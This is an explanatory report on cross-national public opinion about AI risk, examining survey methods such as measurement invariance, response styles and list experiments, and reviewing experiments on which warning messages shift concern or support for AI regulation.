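# Persuading the public about AI risk in different countries, and the evidence on which messages work

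## What it means for a warning about AI to work

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance of harm on the scale of a whole society or larger, such as mass deaths or loss of human control over AI. Existential risk is the part of it that would end humanity or permanently remove its control over its future. Specialists disagree about how large either risk is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median answer to one question about extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, so some researchers must have given far higher numbers than the rest.

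Several organisations try to bring these risks to the public's attention. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky. PauseAI organises protests. Around 300 people came to one in London in February 2026, its biggest so far according to the forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

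Campaigners warn the public about AI risk in countries with different politics, economies and media, and they want to know whether the same warning can work in all of them. That depends first on what they want the warning to do.

### What a message can change

A message can change at least six things in the person who reads or hears it:

- awareness, meaning whether she has heard of the risk at all
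- perceived probability, or how likely she thinks it is
- concern, or how much it worries her
- support for a policy, such as a law or a treaty
- salience, which is how important she holds the issue to be compared with others, such as prices or crime
- action, for example signing a petition, writing to a legislator or joining a protest

People do not reliably move through these stages, from having heard of a danger to doing something about it. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of mainly American and British surveys, warns that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act. The review also draws on a database of 189 studies of public opinion on AI, in which 88% of the questions concerned knowledge and beliefs, 7% behaviour and 4% emotion. Researchers therefore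 know much more about what people think of AI than about how they act.

One experiment measured several of these outcomes at once. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. The survey experiment was about jobs, not catastrophe. They randomly assigned respondents to read either nothing or an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by an invented politician. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.

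Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the share who gave job losses as a reason by 12.1 points. But reading any of the statements, even the optimistic one, made people slightly more favourable to regulation, redistribution and spending on education, so the pessimistic one had no particular advantage in winning support for those policies. It also did not significantly change people's willingness to sign a petition on the website Change.org. About 43% of all respondents said they would sign one, but about 3% did.

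When the researchers re-surveyed 2,991 of the participants about two months later, they found no remaining difference in policy views between the groups. The follow-up was fairly small, so if the four groups were similar in size, it would probably have detected an effect that had kept its full strength, but probably not one that had shrunk by half.

The design limits the result in two other ways. Respondents could not continue until they had correctly answered questions about the statement, so the 6.7 points describe people who had understood the text, and most political speeches get less attention than that. The researchers also could not match signatures on Change.org to the statement each person had read, so they know that the warning barely changed people's intention to sign, but not whether it affected actual signing.

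The gap between 43% and 3% matters for any study that measures "willingness to act", as Social Change Lab did in a March 2026 trial with 3,467 British adults. Willingness may well rank messages in the right order, but it is not a forecast of turnout.

A warning about AI can raise concern without changing which policies people support. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults either to a control group or to read a text in which experts predicted that AI would replace many workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the warnings taken together raised concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or paying to retrain workers. Only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job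 loss on its own. In UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the researchers suggest that people may have found a distant date more credible than an imminent one.

### Five kinds of study

An opinion poll records people's answers at one moment, and the result depends heavily on who answers. In July 2023, YouGov showed 1,001 American voters the Center for AI Safety's sentence word for word, and 70% agreed with it. A 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates used the same words, and about 40% agreed. Many polls on AI have weak samples. Of the 112 studies whose method is recorded in the database used by Dreksler and colleagues, 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments to make them resemble the population, and only 18% drew a random sample from it.

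Pollsters' summaries can mislead as well. In a British government survey, 43% of adults thought AI's risks and benefits were about equal, 28% saw more risks than benefits, and 14% saw more benefits than risks. Reporting only that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one would leave out the largest group. Comparing such figures between countries is also difficult, because people may understand a question differently or have different habits of answering. Even a perfect poll would not measure a message's effect, because the respondents have not received one.

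In a pre-post design, researchers question the same people before and after a message, often without a comparison group. Kestin and Soares did this at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares summarised the argument of his book for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put questions and counterarguments to him for another 35 before the audience did the same. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them could be matched across both surveys. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

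That makes the change look bigger than it was. Of the 89 respondents, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change was clearest among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, of whom 9 raised their answers and none lowered them. Something in the event very likely changed their answers. But without a comparison group, nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from social pressure to give a high answer, which Kestin and Soares name as a limitation. They also note that the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Another limitation is that the speaker co-wrote the study.

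MaxDiff is a survey method that ranks messages by repeatedly showing people a few at a time and asking them to pick the most and least compelling. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 respondents in which messages about jobs and children ranked as the most likely to mobilise people, and existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. These rankings reflect stated preferences, and people are not always good judges of what would change their minds. The rankings are also only relative, so they don't show how many people any message would persuade.

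Measuring a message's effect requires a randomized experiment, like the two on jobs above. Because chance decides who sees the message, the groups should otherwise be alike on average, so the difference between them afterwards is the treatment effect, meaning the change the message caused. This is the strongest evidence available on persuasion, but it covers only a particular text, read once by particular people in a particular month, usually without an opponent's reply.

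A conjoint experiment also uses randomization, but it varies the proposals rather than the warning. Suppose people choose between two AI treaties that differ at random in how many countries join, who carries out the inspections and what the treaty costs each household. A researcher can estimate from thousands of such choices how much each feature affects people's decisions. A campaigner can learn from this which treaty to ask for, but not whether a warning would make people want a treaty if they didn't already.

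### Rewording a fact and changing the subject

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts forward, such as jobs, children, extinction or national rivalry. Researchers also use the word in a narrower sense, for the way a given fact is worded. *Framing Theory* distinguishes equivalency frames, which present logically the same content in different words, from emphasis frames, which bring up different considerations. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* gives the example of stating the number of families who lose their homes per day or per year. For AI, a campaigner could take AI researchers' median answer and write of a 5% chance of catastrophe, one chance in twenty, or a 95% chance that it will not happen. If she writes about unemployment instead, she changes both the emphasis and the facts she presents.

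Nearly all the tests of AI messages described so far compare texts that emphasize different things, which limits what we can conclude from them. If two texts state the same fact, a difference in response must come from the wording. But if a text about jobs does better than one about extinction, readers may have cared more about jobs, found the claim more familiar or easier to believe, or responded to better writing. Comparing countries is harder still, because even a faithful translation may not carry the same message. "AI will take your job" describes a different prospect where the unemployed keep most of their income than where they lose their health insurance.

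Choosing the right frame can help campaigners, but only to a limited extent. Amsalem and Zoizner reached this conclusion in *Real, but Limited*, which pooled 138 experiments on framing in politics.

### Where support is high and where a message works

Suppose researchers run the same experiment in two invented countries. In country A, support for a policy is 50% among people who saw no message and 53% among people who saw one. In country B, it is 20% without the message and 30% with it. Support is much higher in A, but the treatment effect is larger in B, at 10 points compared with 3. B had more people left to persuade, but the message also won over a larger share of them, 10 of every 80 (12.5%) compared with 3 of every 50 (6%) in A.

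A poll taken before the campaign would have shown 50% in A and 20% in B, but not how much the message would change either figure. A campaigner who read it might well have spent her money in A, where the message has the smaller effect. A may still be the right choice if she only needs a bare majority in a referendum, because a gain of 3 points produces one in A and a gain of 10 points does not in B.

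The evidence is mixed on whether low support means a warning will have a large effect. Battiston and colleagues found that the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic beforehand, which fits the pattern of A and B. In the Harvard audience, however, people's first estimate of the risk did not significantly predict whether they would change it, while how much they had already heard about the subject did. Support can be low because nobody has yet made the case to people or because they have heard it and rejected it, and a warning will presumably have very different effects in those two situations.

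Comparing effects between countries also requires more respondents than detecting an effect in one country. With 1,000 respondents in each group, the 10-point effect in B has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, and the 7-point gap between the two countries' effects has a margin of about 6. With 500 in each group, the margin on the gap grows to about 8, and the researchers could no longer be confident that the countries differ. Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences between the United States, Germany and Italy, but with roughly 900 to 1,100 people per group in each country, by the same arithmetic they could easily have missed a difference of 4 or 5 points.

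People disagree about whether and why a message might have more effect in one country than in another. One view is that a single message can work everywhere with light adaptation, because the danger is the same for everyone and people everywhere care about survival and their children. Others hold that national traditions decide how people hear a warning, including religion, popular stories about machines and a country's past experience with technology. A third view emphasizes economic and political circumstances, above all income, the kind of work people do and whether they trust their government to act. All three views rest partly on surveys in which some countries appear far more worried about AI than others, and there is reason to doubt that the real differences are that large.

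## How far countries differ in worry about AI, and how much of it the surveys create

People who compare worry about AI across countries mostly quote two survey series, by the Pew Research Center in Washington and Ipsos, a French market research company. The questions are mainly about AI in everyday life rather than catastrophe. The surveys measure opinion but don't test how messages affect it.

### Two ways of asking about worry

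For *How People Around the World View AI*, Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April 2025, and 5,023 Americans in June. It asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life makes you feel". Given three options, a median of 34% across the countries said they were more concerned than excited, 42% said they were equally concerned and excited, and 16% said they were more excited than concerned.

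In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025), half of adults in both the United States and Italy were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. A year later, in June 2026, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) put the American figure at 52%, which is too close to 50% to count as a rise.

Ipsos asks people whether they agree with the statement "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous", and separately whether they agree with the same statement ending in "excited". For the 2025 edition, Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that in the 2026 edition, which covered 32 countries, an average of 50% said such products made them nervous and 51% said they made them excited.

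The table shows Pew's 2025 percentages for five countries next to an Ipsos survey result for each. The Ipsos results come from more than one question, so only results from the same question can be compared with each other.

| Country | More concerned | Equally | More excited | Don't know or refused | Ipsos surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 1 | 67% expect AI to eliminate jobs (2025) |
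| Britain | 39 | 46 | 13 | 2 | 62% nervous, 29% excited (2026) |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 1 | Over 60% expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates (2025) |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 | Over 60% expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates (2025) |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 | Over 60% expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates (2025) |

The figures on jobs need some caution. Stanford HAI's report gives them in its text, but the accompanying chart, credited to Ipsos and Google, shows answers to a different question, about whether to put scientific progress or regulation first.

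In Britain, 39% were mainly concerned in Pew's survey and 62% were nervous in Ipsos'. These results are compatible because the surveys count people who are both worried and excited differently. Pew puts them in a middle category, outside the 39%, while Ipsos counts them as nervous. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness often occur in the same person.

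Because of this, the two kinds of question can rank countries in opposite orders. Suppose that in country C, 30% of people are only worried about AI, 50% are both worried and excited, 10% are only excited and 10% feel neither. In country D, 45% are only worried, 5% are both, 40% are only excited and 10% feel neither. Ipsos would find a larger share of people nervous in C, 80% against 50%. But if the people with mixed feelings chose the middle answer, Pew would find a larger share mainly concerned in D, 45% against 30%.

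The gap in worry between Americans and South Koreans depends heavily on how the same survey answers are grouped. The usual headline figure counts only people who are more concerned than excited about AI, which is 50% of Americans and 16% of South Koreans. But many South Koreans say they are equally concerned and excited. Including people who gave that answer in both countries raises the figures to 88% and 77% and shrinks the gap from 34 points to 11.

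Pew and Ipsos also asked about different things. Before asking how people felt about AI, Pew described it as technology that learns human tasks, such as recognising speech or pictures. Ipsos asked about AI products and services. Neither headline figure would reveal the fears of someone who is relaxed about voice recognition and shopping recommendations but afraid that companies will lose control of far more capable systems.

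### Words that change in translation

A translated question can become stronger or weaker without anyone noticing. "Concerned" is a mild word for worry in English, but the French *concerné* usually means "affected" or "involved", so a translator has to use another word, and the obvious choices are closer to "worried" or "anxious". Translators may also have to choose between a word for "risk" that suggests odds and one that suggests danger. A small shift in strength matters when a question requires respondents to weigh one feeling against another.

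The usual safeguard is back-translation, in which a second translator puts the text back into the original language for comparison with the original. Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025), in *GAAIS-J*, used back-translation and expert review to check a Japanese version of a standard set of questions on attitudes to AI. When 3,689 people in Japan answered the questions, one item still fitted so poorly with the others that the researchers removed it. The translation may not have been at fault, because an item can also work badly in its original language, but the result shows that a question can pass expert review and still work badly when the public answers it.

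Routine data checks do not rule out the possibility that survey questions meant different things in different languages. *Conditional Values*, an October 2026 study of attitudes to AI in 24 national samples, handles missing answers and survey dates carefully. Its main results barely changed when the analysis used only the 170 of 192 components with enough answers in every country. Yet it states that such checks "do not establish language invariance".

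The name of the technology may matter less than one would expect, at least for some questions. In an experiment from a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, 2,000 Americans rated the statement that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots", chosen at random, need careful management. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*, an appendix to that report, shows no significant difference between the three versions. The terms did bring different things to mind. In another experiment in the same survey, reading "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" affected whether respondents thought an application used the technology, for nine of the ten applications listed. Perhaps the wording had no significant effect in the first experiment because hardly anyone disagreed with the statement.

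Zhang and Dafoe also compared the Americans with Europeans who had answered the same statement in Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. In the United States 82% agreed, and 88% did in the European Union. Europeans appear slightly more cautious only because more of them gave an opinion. Among Americans, 12% said they didn't know, compared with 5% of Europeans. Without those people, agreement is 93% in both places.

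Even when a survey is translated perfectly, people can associate the same word with different ideas. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026, including China, Taiwan, Germany and the United States. They expected people who saw more risk in AI to be less willing to support its military use, but found the opposite. They suggest that some respondents see military AI as a strategic necessity because it is dangerous. If so, some people who call AI risky want to restrain it, while others want their own country to have it too.

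### Testing whether a question measures the same thing

Measurement invariance is the condition that a survey question measures the same thing in the same way in every group compared. Researchers usually test it with a simple model of how people answer:

answer = a + b × worry + noise

Here *a* is the answer a person would give with no worry at all, and *b* is how strongly her answer responds to her real worry. If *a* and *b* are the same in two countries, a difference in average answers reflects a difference in worry. But if people in both countries are equally worried, and a harsher translation lowers every answer in one of them by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, the averages will still differ by 0.4 points. A newspaper could then wrongly report that the country with the lower average is calmer.

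Nobody can observe worry directly, so the test needs several questions on the same subject. Researchers first check whether the questions belong together in each group (configural invariance). They then check whether the model can use the same *b* for every group without fitting much worse (metric invariance), and then whether it can also use the same *a* (scalar invariance). A fair comparison of averages requires scalar invariance for at least most of the questions.

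*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) gives a worked example, though it compares people's answers about different uses of AI rather than countries. Making *b* equal across groups did not significantly worsen the fit (p = .052), but making *a* equal as well did (p = .008). The researchers then let two of the *a* values differ between groups, which made the fit acceptable again (p = .094), and went on to compare averages. This remedy, called partial invariance, works when *a* or *b* differs between groups for only a few questions.

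The same problem tends to arise in comparisons between countries. Jungherr and colleagues tested their six questions on support for military AI as measures of one attitude, and found metric but not scalar invariance. Their evidence is therefore good on what correlates with support within the nine countries, but weaker on which country supports military AI most. Their finding that fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country is more reliable, because it compares answers within each country.

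Research on other subjects suggests how much this can matter. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) reports that large survey programmes disagree about the same countries. It treats its own national scores on social liberalism as a ranking rather than a measurement, and advises that caution even for the countries at either end. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) re-examined a survey of trust in scientists in 68 countries and regions, and found that some places changed rank depending on the scoring method.

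A method called alignment can help when survey questions fail strict tests of invariance, which check whether they work the same way in each country. It looks for the set of national averages that requires the fewest large differences in how the questions work, but it assumes that most questions work alike in most countries, which is what is in doubt. Researchers disagree about whether a meaningful comparison needs invariance at all, and many don't test for it. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* reports that German participants were much more positive about AI than Serbian ones, by about 0.8 standard deviations, and adds that nobody had checked whether the scale worked the same way in both countries.

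Researchers can't check Pew's headline figure this way, because Pew asked only one question about concern and excitement and the check needs several to compare. They can only see whether other questions, put to other samples, give results in the same direction.

### Habits of answering

A response style is a habit of answering in a certain way regardless of the question's content. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and others to choose the middle of a scale. If such habits are more common in one country than another, the survey results will differ even if opinion is the same.

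Answering styles can also hide or reverse real differences. *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020), an analysis on a psychology blog, compared Americans' and Japanese people's ratings of their own personalities. The American ratings showed a strong halo bias, a tendency to describe oneself favourably on everything. Correcting for it changed the order, and the Japanese came out as more conscientious, extraverted and open to experience than the Americans. The correction depends on the statistical model behind it, and people have more room to flatter themselves when rating their own character than when rating their feelings about AI.

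A habit of agreeing with survey statements can distort Ipsos's results, because a person who agrees with everything counts as both nervous and excited. Such a habit should raise both figures, and a habit of disagreeing should lower both. Neither can explain Britain's results, where nervousness is 12 points above the Ipsos average and excitement is 22 points below it. Subtracting excitement from nervousness removes most of the effect of either habit, provided it affects both statements about equally, and leaves Britain at +33 and the average country at −1.

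The greater danger in Pew's question is that people will choose the middle option, because "equally concerned and excited" is an easy answer for someone who hasn't thought about AI or doesn't like to take sides. Psychologists have long suspected that people in some cultures choose the middle more often than people in others. Among the 25 countries Pew surveyed, the share who chose it was highest in South Korea (61%), Japan (55%) and Germany (53%).

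One way to allow for this is to look only at people who took a side. Of those, 83% in the United States were mainly concerned, 75% in Britain, 64% in Japan, 54% in India and 42% in South Korea. The order is almost the same as in the table, but India and Japan are further apart, and the gap between the United States and South Korea is 41 points instead of 34. This assumes that people in the middle would have split the same way as their compatriots if pressed, which they might not have. South Korea would reach the American 50% only if a little over half of its middle group were in fact mainly concerned and none of the American middle group were.

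### Comparing oneself with one's neighbours

People may also judge themselves by the standards of those around them. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, called this the reference-group effect and explained it with height. A man of 5'9" will feel rather tall in a country where men average 5'8", while a man of 5'11" will feel rather short where they average 6'0". A survey that asked both men whether they were tall would wrongly suggest that the first was taller.

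Specialists on both cultures regarded East Asians as more collectivistic than North Americans, meaning that they put the group's goals before their own, but questionnaires did not show this difference. Heine and colleagues found that the expected difference grew when they changed whom people compared themselves with. Answers also differed more between people of different cultural backgrounds living in the same country, who had more similar neighbours to compare themselves with, than between people in different countries. *What do cross-national comparisons of personality traits tell us?* found a similar problem with conscientiousness. Behavioural and demographic signs of it matched what people said about their nation's character, but not how they rated themselves.

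Other researchers doubt that the effect is so strong. *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* used two large international surveys in which people placed themselves on a scale of social status. People in rich countries placed themselves higher on average than people in poor ones, which would not have happened if everyone had compared themselves only with compatriots. This rules out the extreme version of the effect, in which local comparison removes every national difference. A weaker version is still possible, because differences in wealth between countries are so large that they would probably appear in the answers despite a partial bias.

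An American who is moderately worried about AI may call herself calm because she knows many people who are more worried, while a South Korean with the same feelings but calmer acquaintances may call herself worried. This reference-group effect would make the two countries look more alike than they are, which counts against the sceptic's view that surveys create the difference.

Heine and colleagues discuss more objective answers as a remedy. A researcher can ask people how likely they think a particular event is, or whether they have avoided a particular product, instead of whether they are "very concerned". Researchers can also ask everyone to read the same short description of an invented person and rate how concerned that person is, which shows what "concerned" means in each country. Both methods make the survey longer, and the description helps only if people everywhere understand it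 in the same way. Probability answers are also hard to interpret, because many people say "50%" when they mean that they have no idea.

### Who answers

Ipsos conducts its AI survey mostly online. Online surveys can reach almost everyone in rich countries, but in poorer ones they tend to miss rural people, poorer people and those with less education. Stanford HAI describes this problem in another survey, a University of Melbourne and KPMG study of 48,340 people in 47 countries, where the Nigerian respondents were more urban and more educated than Nigerians in general.

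In that online survey, over 80% of employees in India and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work. Pew, which interviewed people in person in both countries, found that 35% of Indian adults had heard nothing about AI and only 14% had heard a lot. Both results could be right, because one survey covered employees and the other covered all adults, but the online survey alone would give a misleading picture of India as a whole.

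People who are online almost constantly are also less worried. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that in Greece, 20% of them were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52% of those online less often. At those rates, about 26% of a Greek sample would be mainly concerned if constant users made up 80% of it, and about 46% if they made up 20%. The makeup of the sample alone would change the result by about 20 points. An online panel in a poorer country will therefore probably make the country look more enthusiastic than it is.

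The differences between countries in the Melbourne survey remained after researchers adjusted the samples for age and education. But the adjustment gives more weight to the few older or less educated people on the panel, who have internet access and like filling in surveys. It cannot account for the opinions of people who are not on the panel.

Interviews by phone or in person reach more people, but some of them give no opinion. In Pew's survey, 26% of respondents in India and 20% each in Turkey and Nigeria gave none. Poushter and colleagues found that in many countries older people were both more likely to be concerned and less likely to answer, so concern there may be somewhat higher than the figures suggest. In the United States, Pew draws its panel from a random sample of addresses. Even so, its methodology for *How People Around the World View AI* gives an overall response rate of 3%,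 counting as nonrespondents everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it.

The way people answered also differed by country. Of the 5,023 Americans in the June 2025 survey, 4,842 answered on a screen. In most other countries people spoke to an interviewer, and may have been reluctant to sound gloomy or ignorant. The only other country that relied on an online panel was Australia, where 49% were mainly concerned, nearly the same as in the United States. But answering on a screen cannot be the main reason for high levels of worry, because the shares were similar among Italians (50%) and Greeks (47%), who answered by phone, and Brazilians (48%), who answered face to face.

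### What people keep to themselves

Preference falsification means stating an opinion other than one's own because of social or political pressure. A Chinese citizen who worries about AI may prefer not to tell a stranger, since her government promotes the technology. Pew's 25-country survey did not include China, but Ipsos's 2025 survey did, and respondents in China and Indonesia reported the most excitement about AI of all the countries covered.

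Researchers look for hidden opinions with a list experiment. They show one random group four harmless statements and another group the same four plus a sensitive one. They ask only how many statements each person agrees with, so nobody has to reveal which ones. If the average is 2.0 in the first group and 2.6 in the second, about 60% of people must agree with the sensitive statement. If 85% agree when asked openly, about 25% of people seem to be saying something they don't believe.

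Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg ran four such experiments in an online survey in China, published in 2019. Each tested a statement of support for the political system, and direct questions overstated agreement by about 25 percentage points on all four. If Chinese respondents exaggerated their enthusiasm for AI by the same amount, much of China's apparent optimism would disappear, and income and trust in government may explain some of the rest. AI is surely a less dangerous subject than the regime, so the real exaggeration is probably smaller, but we can't estimate it from these experiments.

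List experiments are also imprecise. With 1,000 people in each group, and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error is around 9 percentage points either way, compared with 3 for a direct question put to 1,000 people. Some respondents will still suspect that the survey can identify them.

### How much of the difference is real

A sceptic can make a strong case that the differences between countries in worry and hope about AI largely reflect how people respond to surveys. Nobody can test whether Pew's question measures the same thing in every country. Americans answered it on a screen, in English or Spanish, and South Koreans over the phone, in Korean. The largest differences depend on how we treat a middle category that people may choose out of habit. Respondents also judge themselves against the people around them, samples miss villagers, and political caution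 affects answers, each more in some countries than in others. Several of these errors can be as large as 20 points, while the gap between the United States and the median country is only 16.

For many pairs of countries, the surveys probably create much of the apparent difference in worry about AI. In Pew's headline figures, 39% of Britons and 50% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. But the shares are 85% and 88% when people who are equally concerned and excited are included, and Ipsos places both countries among the more anxious English-speaking ones. There is little reason to think a campaigner would notice any difference in worry between them.

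The difference between the United States and South Korea is harder to attribute to the surveys. It remains when we drop the middle category. It also appears in the question about jobs, which asks for a prediction, so the answers don't depend on how "concerned" was translated or how people balance worry against excitement. Two thirds of Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs, while over 60% of South Koreans expected it to create more than it eliminates. Japan differs from the United States in the same way on jobs, but is roughly halfway between the other two countries on Pew's question. South Korea and Japan are rich democracies where nearly everyone is online, so neither the omission of villagers without internet access nor fear of the government plausibly explains the difference.

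India's result is less certain because so many people there gave no opinion. But even if all of them were mainly concerned, the total would be 45%, below the American 50%. Nervousness in India also rose 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest rise of any country in the Ipsos survey, while excitement rose 2 points. A habit of agreeing with survey statements would have raised both, so it doesn't explain the gap between the two rises.

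Americans very likely worry more about everyday AI than South Koreans, Japanese and Indians do, but nobody knows by how much, and "three times as worried" is almost certainly wrong. The difference is not necessarily permanent, either. The share of Americans who were mainly concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023 in response to the same question. Among Americans under 30, it rose from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

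## The case that one message can serve everywhere

A campaigner can use the same warning in two countries if enough people in each already want what she is asking for, even if they aren't equally worried about AI. There is a good argument that enough do. In very different countries, most people say that AI needs regulation, and when they have to choose, they tend to prefer rules that protect people to rules that promote the technology. If she says that companies are building powerful AI without adequate safeguards, and that the law should require those safeguards, most of her listeners would only have to apply a view they already hold. She would still have to translate the message, find local examples and name the right ministry, but she could use the same argument in both countries.

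An Australian campaign already takes this approach. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) describes Australians as not opposed to innovation but wanting guardrails to keep them safe, and reports that 46% think AI's risks outweigh its benefits. A campaign has an interest in finding that the public agrees with it, but academic researchers have found similar preferences in several other countries.

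### An experiment in seven countries

The most direct evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), which reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents first rated how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral. The average answer was 5.3, and no country's average was below 4.7.

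They then ran a conjoint experiment on proposals for regulating AI, which varied in three features:

- its purpose, which was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"
- who would develop the rules, either government authorities or technology firms
- whether the rules would be national or international

Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. They picked the proposal they preferred in each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. Before each set of three, they read a few sentences on the hopes and fears about AI in that field. The text on warfare, for example, mentioned advantages on the battlefield as well as arms races and human responsibility.

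Lundgren and Tallberg report a marginal mean for each feature, which is the percentage of proposals with that feature that people chose, whatever else the proposals contained. Because people always chose one proposal out of two, a feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 50%. The marginal mean was about 56% for safety and about 44% for innovation, a gap of 12.5 percentage points.

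The gap understates the preference for safety. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so nobody could express that preference, and these pairs pull both figures towards 50%. In the other 57%, a safety proposal faced an innovation proposal, and people must have chosen safety about 61% of the time, because 0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × 61% is about 56%.

The other two features mattered much less. People preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points each. The preference for safety was about as strong for the workplace and policing as for warfare. It also did not depend on whether people were on the political left or right, which should reassure campaigners who worry that their cause will become partisan.

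### Where the preference for safety is strong and where it is weak

The table shows average support for regulating AI in each country, followed by three gaps from the experiment, in percentage points. A negative gap means people leaned towards the second option. An asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically significant.

| Country | Support for regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
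|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.5 | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 5.3 | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 5.4 | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 5.1 | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 5.3 | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 4.8 | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 5.6 | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

By the same calculation, Britons chose safety almost 70% of the time when it competed with innovation, Americans about 65%, Brazilians about 58% and people in China 51%.

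China and India are the main difficulty in using a safety message everywhere. The p-value for China was 0.072, so a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if Chinese people had no preference. India's gap also fell just short of significance. Both gaps became significant when Lundgren and Tallberg left out the weights that make each sample resemble the population, but this hardly matters for China, where the margin of error is about 1.4 points and even the top of the range is below 3. India's result is less certain because the online panel reached few Indians with little schooling, and some of them counted as much as 17 average respondents in the weighted results. The real gap there could be anywhere from zero to about 6 points.

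Chinese respondents gave the highest average support for regulation, though the way they tend to answer surveys may have raised it. They hardly cared whether regulation served safety or innovation, so wanting AI regulated does not necessarily mean wanting safety to come first. They cared most that the government should make the rules.

The other two features also divide the countries. Brazilians leaned slightly towards letting technology firms regulate themselves. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans showed no clear preference between national and international ones. This is awkward for campaigners who want an AI treaty, because it would most need to include the United States and China. But it does not mean that people there oppose one. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that the public expects both national and international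 regulation, an answer the experiment did not allow.

A message meant to suit all seven countries would therefore have to ask for safety without saying who should write the rules or at what level, which would make it a rather vague demand to put to a legislator.

### Whether people in other countries care

People can prefer safety without thinking the issue is important. Public First, a London consultancy, asked about importance in a 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Nigeria, Vietnam, Poland, Japan and the United States, but not China. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. That figure pools all respondents, so it does not show that a third of people in every country are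 concerned.

The poll also comes closer to catastrophic risk than the Swedish experiment does. Loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". But YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that only 9–16% of people in each country surveyed picked AI or robots as one of the three likeliest causes of human extinction, while 53–65% picked nuclear war. Someone who fears losing control of AI may not think of it as a cause of extinction, or may expect nuclear war to come first.

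Fear of losing jobs is more widespread. In 34 of the 37 countries covered by Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years than to increase it. In South Korea, the United States and Australia, around 70% or more expected job losses.

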